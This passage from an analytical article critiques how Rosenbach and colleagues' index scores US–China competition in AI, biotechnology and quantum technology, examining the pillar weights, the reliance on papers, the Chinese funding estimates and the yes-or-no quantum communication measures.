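Some of the measures are crude. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that publications do not capture practical expertise, especially in companies, and that a ranking of supercomputers leaves out much of the computing capacity used for AI. The number of internet users is a poor measure of how much good training data a developer has. Funding is the hardest to compare because the Chinese state invests through funds that mix public and private money. Rosenbach and colleagues added $2.16 billion to China's total for these funds, and other sources they consulted also showed the United States well ahead.

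In biotechnology, three pillars combine papers with other measures. Human capital (25%) combines highly cited research with the number of employees at leading drug and biotechnology companies. Genetic engineering (15%) combines papers with notable achievements such as new treatments, and vaccine research (15%) combines papers with the number of COVID-19 vaccines. If the two measures in each pillar count equally, papers account for 27.5% of the total. Patents account for another 20% through the pharmaceutical production pillar, in which China leads.

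The American strengths are genetic engineering, vaccines, agriculture and protection against biological threats. Genetic engineering is the least secure, because half of that pillar's score depends on papers from ASPI's technology tracker, which now ranks China first. The index also gives 5% of the score to genetically modified crops and 5% to biological security, which a count of biotechnology papers would not measure.

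Papers count most in quantum technology, where they alone determine the score for sensing (15%) and contribute to the scores for communication and computing (15% each). Rosenbach and colleagues credit China with a "substantial edge" in sensing and communication. This is an odd description for sensing, since China's lead in the ASPI data that the index uses was tiny in 2019–2023, though the index's separate measure of citations may have widened the gap.

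Funding makes up 20% of the quantum score and is especially uncertain. Rosenbach and colleagues estimate Chinese public funding at about $9 billion for 2021 to 2023, by taking three fifths of a reported five-year plan of $15.3 billion. That is about $3 billion a year, at the top of the range of estimates that Parker and colleagues found. A lower figure would increase the American lead.

The talent score (15% of the total) counts start-ups and university groups, which favors the United States over China, where state laboratories do much of the research. Policy, security and international agreements make up another 20%.

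For quantum communication, the index considers papers, whether a country has completed a quantum key distribution experiment, and whether it has a satellite for quantum communication. The last two are yes-or-no measures, so China's fiber line between Beijing and Shanghai earns no more credit than a single successful experiment.
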